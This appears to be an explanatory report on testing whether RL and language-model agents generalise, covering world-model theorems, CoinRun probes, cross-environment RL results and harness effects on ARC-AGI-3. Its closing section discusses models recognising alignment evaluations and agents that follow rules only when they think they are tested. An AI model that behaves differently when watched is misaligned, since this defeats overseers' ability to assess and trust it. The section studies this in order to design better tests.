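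The proof works by offering the agent bets. Imagine a robot that pushes a stiff door, which opens 70% of the time. Its goal is either to press a red button and then open the door at most k times in ten attempts, or to press a blue button and then open it more than k times. Pressing a button commits the robot to one side of the bet:

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better button |
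|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

A good agent switches buttons at k = 7, so an observer who knows nothing about the door can estimate its probability as 7/10. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If δ is 0.2, it must still switch at 7, because the wrong button would lower its chance of success too much at both 6 and 7. If δ is 0.4, it could press blue at 7, and the estimate would be less precise. Repeating the procedure for every action and pair of states recovers the whole model.

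This result requires goals that take several steps to reach. An agent that only has to reach a state at the next step needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If one door opened 70% of the time and another 50%, it would choose the first, and it would make the same choice if the figures were 90% and 20%. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent has only such immediate goals, even a perfect agent's choices give no useful bound on the transition probabilities.

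One experiment tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so they didn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Even so, the average error of the recovered model shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

Two later papers relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only average success over a specified set of bets, instead of success at every goal. With 1,000 attempts per bet and an average shortfall of 2%, its formula limits the average error to about 8 points plus a much smaller term.

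In this theorem, "contains a world model" means only that somebody could compute the model from the agent's choices. That would be true even of an enormous table that listed an action for every goal and history. Richens and colleagues state that the result does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem also concerns many goals in one environment, so it can't establish that the agent would succeed in a different one.

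### Success under many changes

An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns changes to the environment and is closer to the question of generalisation. The environment is a set of variables that influence one another, such as clouds and rain. The agent observes some of them, makes one decision, and receives a payoff that depends on its decision and the variables. The changes include fixing a variable's value, shifting it, reversing it, and every random mixture of such changes. The agent is told which change has taken place.

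If the agent's regret, meaning its shortfall from the best possible expected payoff, is at most δ under every one of these changes, its decisions determine an approximate causal model. For each variable v and each combination of its direct causes, pa(v), the model's probability P′ satisfies

|P′(v | pa(v)) − P(v | pa(v))| ≤ γ(δ)

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. A perfect agent therefore reveals the exact model, including which variables cause which. An agent with a little regret reveals an approximate one, which may lack some weak causal links. The theorem holds for almost all environments, with exceptions only for finely tuned cases. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret under such changes.

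The proof again looks for the point where the agent changes its mind. Suppose an umbrella is worth 1 point more than no umbrella in rain and 1 point less in dry weather. The tester wants to know r, the chance of rain under a cloudy sky. With probability q, the tester makes the sky cloudy, and otherwise makes the weather dry. The expected advantage of the umbrella is

q(2r − 1) − (1 − q)

which is zero when q = 1/(2r). If the agent starts taking the umbrella at q = 0.625, then r must be 0.8. The tester can look for the corresponding probability under a clear sky in a similar way. If the two probabilities differ, clouds influence rain.

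An agent needs more knowledge to cope with changes to its environment than to pursue many goals in an unchanged one. Suppose a lamp and a heater always go on and off together. An agent can pursue any goal in that room without knowing which one controls the other. But if somebody forces the lamp off, the agent needs to know this to predict whether the room will cool down.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the variables that determine its payoff. Labelling a picture meets this assumption, but playing a video game doesn't, because each move changes what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, but their proof doesn't cover them.

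### Why existing test suites fall short

The suites described in earlier sections don't come close to meeting all these conditions. Atari and Procgen agents have one fixed objective per game and receive no goals as input. SpecRLBench gives its agents goals written in a formal language, but it tests a sample of instructions, not a complete set of bets about how the environment behaves. Its longest sequences had ten targets, while the depth-101 goals in the numerical example above involve 50 attempts at the same action.

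The theorem on goals also requires a bound for every goal, and no tester could check them all. Cifuentes points out that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A quantity that grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ passes 10¹⁹ when n is 6. The proofs need far fewer goals, but still too many to test in an ordinary game. A mouse and a piece of cheese on a 20-by-20 grid can be arranged in 160,000 ways. With four actions, there are about 100 billion possible transitions, and a tester who knows nothing about the game in advance needs a separate series of bets for each one.

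Measuring the shortfall is also difficult because it requires knowing the best possible success rate. A program can calculate this for a small maze, but nobody knows it for most games. To meet the conditions of the theorem on changes, a tester would have to alter every variable that affects the payoff, including hidden ones, in every mixture. HackAtari and KAGE-Bench alter features that their designers selected.

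The theorems are still useful for designing tests. They suggest using goals that take many steps, and choices where the right answer depends on a fact the agent should have learned. They also make the limits of such tests clear. As Nayebi observes, no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent draws distinctions that its goals never test.

### Evidence from inside networks

Because the same behaviour can have several explanations, researchers have also looked for signs of generalisation inside the networks. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the diversity hypothesis, the hypothesis that a network develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training is diverse enough at that level. For example, a network might need to see obstacles in many settings before it develops a feature that responds to obstacles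 themselves.

"Understanding RL Vision" compared CoinRun agents trained on different numbers of levels. Agents trained on more levels did better on new ones, and people could interpret more of their features. The researchers then edited one network's weights so that it no longer responded to a particular hazard, and the agent failed mainly at that hazard. The edit is the stronger evidence because it tested a prediction about behaviour. The link between diversity and interpretability comes from a single game, which falls well short of establishing the paper's hypothesis that interpretable features tend to arise "if and only if" the training distribution is diverse enough.

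An agent can also have a feature that represents obstacles and still pursue the wrong goal, like the agents that ran past the moved coin. The environments therefore have to vary in the properties that distinguish the intended strategy from the alternatives.

Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, tried to predict how well an agent generalises from its network's weights, without running the agent. They trained thousands of agents with PPO and measured each agent's average return in unseen environments. They then trained other networks to predict that return, with a separate predictor for each game. One kind of predictor received all the weights, arranged like an image, and the other received a few statistics for each layer, such as the variance and the largest weight. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured returns for agents set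 aside for testing.

| Game | Predictor using all the weights | Predictor using layer statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Minigrid, a simple grid maze | 0.941 | 0.885 |
| CoinRun | 0.423 | 0.568 |

A correlation of 0.568 means that the predictor accounts for about a third of the variation between CoinRun agents (0.568² = 0.32). The predictor could help a developer choose which agents to test first, but it is far too imprecise to replace the tests. The better results in Minigrid may be partly due to how the researchers chose their agents. They used agents that had each trained in a single environment because the scores varied widely, from agents that didn't generalise at all to ones that generalised fairly well, and large differences are easier to predict. Minigrid also has relatively few layouts, so the researchers added noise to the observations to make the test environments new.

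Moulin and colleagues also added the predicted score to PPO's training objective. Across 30 agents in each game, the modified version averaged higher returns in unseen environments than ordinary PPO. This suggests that the weights carry some usable information about generalisation, though the predicted score may partly reflect how well an agent has learned the game overall. Comparing it with predictions based on training return would help to settle this.

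The predictor is also limited by the test whose scores it was trained to predict. In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that seeks the coin and an equally skilled agent that runs to the right would get the same score, so training on those scores would not lead the predictor to distinguish between them.

### What would justify the claim

Before claiming that a CoinRun agent has learned to seek the coin, a developer should state which environments the claim covers, such as all levels from the standard generator with the coin moved anywhere the character can reach. Otherwise it is unclear whether a failure in a level with invisible platforms would count against the claim.

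Training with the coin in varied positions gives some reason to expect that the agent will learn the right strategy, but doesn't show that it has. The agent may have learned something that works only on its training levels, like the robot with the maps. Variety also isn't strictly necessary, since an agent with suitable built-in structure could learn a general strategy from a few levels.

The tests then have to include levels where the serious rival strategies would lead the agent to a different place than the claimed strategy would. For this claim, the rivals include running right, seeking the wall, returning to the coin's usual position, and seeking only nearby coins. The developer should also record where the agent goes and use the invisible-coin baseline from the previous section. If a rival would produce the same behaviour as the claimed strategy in every test, the results provide no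 evidence against that rival, however many levels the agent solves.

Some of the predictions should be specific and made in advance. The developer might predict that the agent will turn back for a coin it has already passed, then check this in levels that weren't used to form the hypothesis. Anyone can invent a rule that fits results they have already seen, so a correct prediction about new levels is stronger evidence. Brown and Young's model of goal preferences has some support of this kind, because it predicted choices between pairs of objects that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. If the claim is about the training method, the predictions also have to hold for several independently trained agents.

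Widening the range of environments adds strategies that the tests must distinguish. If the levels can also contain gold-coloured gems, "go to the coin" and "go to anything gold" are different strategies, and the results of all the earlier tests are consistent with both.

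## How are agents built on large pretrained models tested in new environments?

Testers run these agents in environments that were not used in their reinforcement learning, much as they test a CoinRun agent on new levels. The results are harder to interpret because the environment may have appeared in the model's pretraining data, the software around the model can change its score by 30 points or more, and the model may identify the situation as a test. Even so, the newest agents can work out how to play hidden games without instructions, often in fewer moves than people need.

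### What the model already knows

A large language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. A vision-language model also learns from images. Developers can then train the model further by reinforcement learning in environments such as simulated shops, households or games. At each step, the agent reads a description of the situation, usually writes some reasoning, and chooses an action.

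It is impossible to list everything a pretrained model has already encountered. A CoinRun network starts from random weights, so the tester knows every level it has seen. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind tested SIMA 2, an agent built on its Gemini model, in games left out of the agent's own training, including a research version of Minecraft. The training data of a model that has learned from much of the web probably includes many guides to Minecraft, so the game was new to the agent only in that it hadn't practised playing it.

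An agent that relies on remembered advice can still be a useful assistant in Minecraft, but its success there is weak evidence that it could work out a game nobody has written about. Testing that ability requires environments that were never public. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a competition in abstract puzzles, explains that the organisers publish top scores only for hidden sets of tasks, to limit overfitting and contamination (the leakage of test material into training data).

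Comparing the agent with the same model before reinforcement learning shows how much the training changed its score, but not what the model learned. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on mathematics and on general questions. On five-option common-sense questions, one model scored 20.1% before training, about the same as guessing, and 50.5% afterwards. The other scored 77.6% before and 76.1% after. The first model may have gained common sense, or it may have learned to express what it already knew in the form the test required.

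### One environment for training, four for testing

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, the March 2026 study mentioned in the first section, measured how much an agent's training in one environment helps in others. It used two versions of the Qwen2.5 language model, with about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and five text environments:

- **WebShop:** find and buy a product that fits a description.
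- **SearchQA:** answer questions with the help of a search engine.
- **TextCraft:** make items from Minecraft by combining materials.
- **ALFWorld:** explore the rooms of a house and carry out chores.
- **BabyAI:** follow instructions in a grid world.

The researchers trained a separate copy of each model in each environment, then tested every copy in all five environments with its weights fixed. The table gives the larger model's scores out of 100, averaged over eight attempts at each task. Scores in bold are from the environment where the copy was trained.

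| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

The larger model gained an average of about 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.44 points in the other four. The smaller model gained about 51 and 3.32 points, respectively. Across both models, 28 of the 40 scores in unfamiliar environments rose and 12 fell. The eight attempts don't capture the variation between training runs, so a change of two or three points in a single score is weak evidence of a real difference.

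New tasks in a familiar environment were a much easier test. When the larger model trained only on the easier half of WebShop's tasks, its score on the harder half rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

The biggest gain in an unfamiliar environment came from training in SearchQA and testing in WebShop, where the larger model's score rose from 28.6 to 47.1. Both environments involve searching. In the example the researchers examined, the original model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar, while the one trained on SearchQA searched for the key details. But training in SearchQA also lowered the score in ALFWorld by almost 10 points. ALFWorld answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens", so an agent with the wrong habits gets no hint about what to change.

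The worst result was for the larger model trained in BabyAI, which lost an average of 3.23 points in the other environments. Nearly all of this came from WebShop, where its score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. The researchers think the agent had come to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. This can't be the whole explanation, because none of the other four environments provides such a list, yet the same agent improved in two of them, and the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after training in BabyAI. Researchers could test the explanation directly by hiding the list during BabyAI training, or adding one to WebShop, and checking whether the drop disappears.

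In further experiments, the researchers trained agents in two environments, one after the other, and tested them in the remaining three. The order made a large difference. Agents trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft, and 10 points higher in ALFWorld, than agents trained in the reverse order. Agents trained in all five environments did well in all five, but this left no unfamiliar environment to test them in.

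### When practising on the test questions makes no difference

For models trained on mathematics problems and other static questions, the usual difference between familiar and unfamiliar test items can almost vanish. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured this with the Oracle Performance Gap:

OPG = (P_oracle − P_train) / P_oracle

P_train is the test accuracy of a model trained on separate training questions, and P_oracle is the test accuracy of a model trained on the test questions themselves. Unlike the generalisation gap, the OPG compares two models on the same set of questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two sets of mathematics problems.

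| Problems and model | Before training | Trained on training problems | Trained on test problems | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 3B | 62.2 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 0.0% |
| MATH, 7B | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.1% |
| GSM8K, 3B | 83.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 1.1% |
| GSM8K, 7B | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.2% |

With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, the OPG was between about 5% and 36%. Chen and colleagues conclude that using unseen test questions is no longer enough. They argue that a test can't distinguish good generalisation from bad if models score the same whether or not they were trained on it.

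Successful generalisation would also produce a small OPG. Without seeing the test problems, the smaller model got about 81% of the possible gain on GSM8K and all of it on MATH. But the possible gain was small. Training on the MATH test problems themselves raised the model's accuracy by only 2.4 points, and it still got more than a third of them wrong, so it evidently hadn't memorised the answers. If training on the test problems improves a model's accuracy so little, the OPG will be small whether or not the model generalises well.

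Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a small gap. The deeper CoinRun network trained on 100 levels had a success rate of 99.4% on those levels and 66.6% on the test levels. If training on the test levels had raised its success rate there to 99.4% as well, its OPG would be about 33%.

Contamination could also make the gap small, because if the test problems were in the pretraining data, both models had already been trained on them. Chen and colleagues reply that the trained models did better than the original one, but that could be because training helped them use solutions they had partly memorised. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is also weak evidence, because fine-tuning damaged the models. On MATH, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 31.0% when it was fine-tuned on worked solutions to the training problems, and to 40.0% even when it was fine-tuned on the test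 problems.

Their other experiments support the conclusion better. In one, they rewrote problems to include a false rule, such as that addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division, and told the models to follow it. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one. In the examples they give, the models ignored the new rule and used the ordinary one. This test is similar to changing one feature of an Atari game, and it revealed a weakness that new problems from the original source had not. Since Chen and colleagues report no results for the original models on the altered problems, the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the weakness.

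In another experiment, they trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five groups of 80 that were progressively less similar. The larger model gained 7.25 points on the most similar group and lost 2.5 on the least similar. It is plausible that the gain shrinks as the problems become less similar, but a loss of 2.5 points is only two problems out of 80, too few to show that training did harm.

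So unseen test items are still necessary, but if they come from the same source as the training items, they aren't enough to support a claim about unfamiliar kinds of problem. For the same reason, 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels couldn't show whether an agent was seeking the coin.

### ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions

The ARC Prize foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test whether an agent can work out an unfamiliar game by playing it. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a set of legal actions. It gets no rules, no stated goal and no list of objects, so it has to experiment to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. Some of the games are public, and a "semi-private" set is kept back for official scores.

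An agent's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it takes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisers first tested about 500 members of the public, who between them could solve every game. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A score of 100% means the agent completed every level in no more actions than the baseline. An agent can lose points either by failing a level or by taking more actions than the baseline, so a score of 70% is not a success rate.

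Counting actions also penalises algorithms that memorise, such as the Brute. The games are deterministic, so the Brute could eventually find a winning sequence, but the thousands of actions it needed to find one would give it a very low score.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best score was 0.51%. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard software.

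Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had already reached 99.9% in September with the adapted software. In one of those runs, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in a compact shorthand of its own, recording the objects, their positions, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans. An agent that finishes hidden games this efficiently, without being told the goal, must be learning a lot about each game as it plays. Such a result is much better evidence of a general strategy than a high score in games the agent has practised.

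ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations. Models developed after March 2026 may also have learned about the benchmark from its public games and published replays. A model can't memorise solutions to the hidden games, but it could still learn what sorts of puzzle the designers tend to invent.

Smaller systems have also made progress. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% in the ARC-AGI-3 competition, running an openly available model on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tries short sequences of actions to test its ideas about a game. It then saves files containing the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any useful programs, which it can read later. Its weights were not trained on the test games, so this counts as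 a zero-shot test. But the agent learns a great deal during the test through its files, so its actions depend only partly on its fixed weights.

### The same model with two scores

The software that connects a model to an environment is called a harness. It controls what input the model receives at each step, what it can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize reports results with two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The provider adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condense long histories.

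| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* doesn't label the harness, but its figures for the other models match their adapter scores.

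Each row compares two scores from the same model, so differences in knowledge or training can't explain the gap. The two runs differ mainly in how much of its earlier reasoning the model can use. With the standard harness, the model loses its reasoning after every move and has only its notes to work from. A low score may therefore reflect poor notes rather than an inability to understand the game.

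In July, OpenAI objected to the harness used to test GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, where the model scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose to 38.3% when the reasoning was preserved and old history was summarised. GPT-5.6 Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a common setup without company-specific settings allows a fair comparison between models.

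Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. A test of whether a complete system can handle unfamiliar games should use the harness the system would have in practice. A comparison of models under equal conditions needs a common harness, although that harness may still suit some models better than others. The choice can affect the ranking, as Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard column and slightly behind it in the other.

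Comparing scores from different setups exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW itself, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

The harness can matter more than the model's reasoning effort. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning effort setting, including none. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%.

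Designers can also fit a harness to the games, just as they can overfit a learning algorithm to a benchmark. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this harness and no change to its weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. Two Claude models used together reached about 99%. The standard harness had therefore left much of the models' ability unused. But the designers could study the public games while they worked. They also reran any game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result. A single attempt at each hidden game would be a fairer test of whether the harness generalises.

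### Agents that suspect a test

Unlike an Atari network, which has no concept of a test, a language model has been trained on text about AI evaluations and can recognise signs of one, such as an artificial scenario or an implausibly convenient temptation. Alignment evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for instance when it has an opportunity to break a rule. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

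Whether an agent can recognise a test matters a great deal for claims about what it would choose to do, but less for a score on ARC-AGI-3, since an agent can't win a game merely by realising that it's a test. An agent that always follows the rules and one that follows them only when it thinks it's being tested will behave the same way in every test they recognise, so good behaviour in those tests can't show which policy an agent has.

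With a rate of 96%, the tester has little evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. In 1,000 cases, only 40 would contain no sign of suspicion. Even if the model behaved well in all 40, its rate of bad behaviour in cases like those could be as high as 3/40, or 7.5%, by the rule of thumb from the section on sample sizes. The model might also have been suspicious in some of the 40 without writing it down, since the institute found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The 96% figure doesn't show that suspicion changed the model's behaviour, because the model may have considered that it was in a test without believing it, or believed it and acted as it would anywhere else.

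Comparing the scenarios in which the agent suspects a test with the others could mislead the tester, because they may also differ in other ways, such as how strong a temptation they offer. It would be better to write pairs of scenarios that present the same choice, one with obvious signs of a test and one closely modelled on ordinary use, and compare what the agent does in each. If its behaviour changes, it depends on those signs. If it doesn't, the agent may be consistent, or it may have recognised both scenarios as tests.
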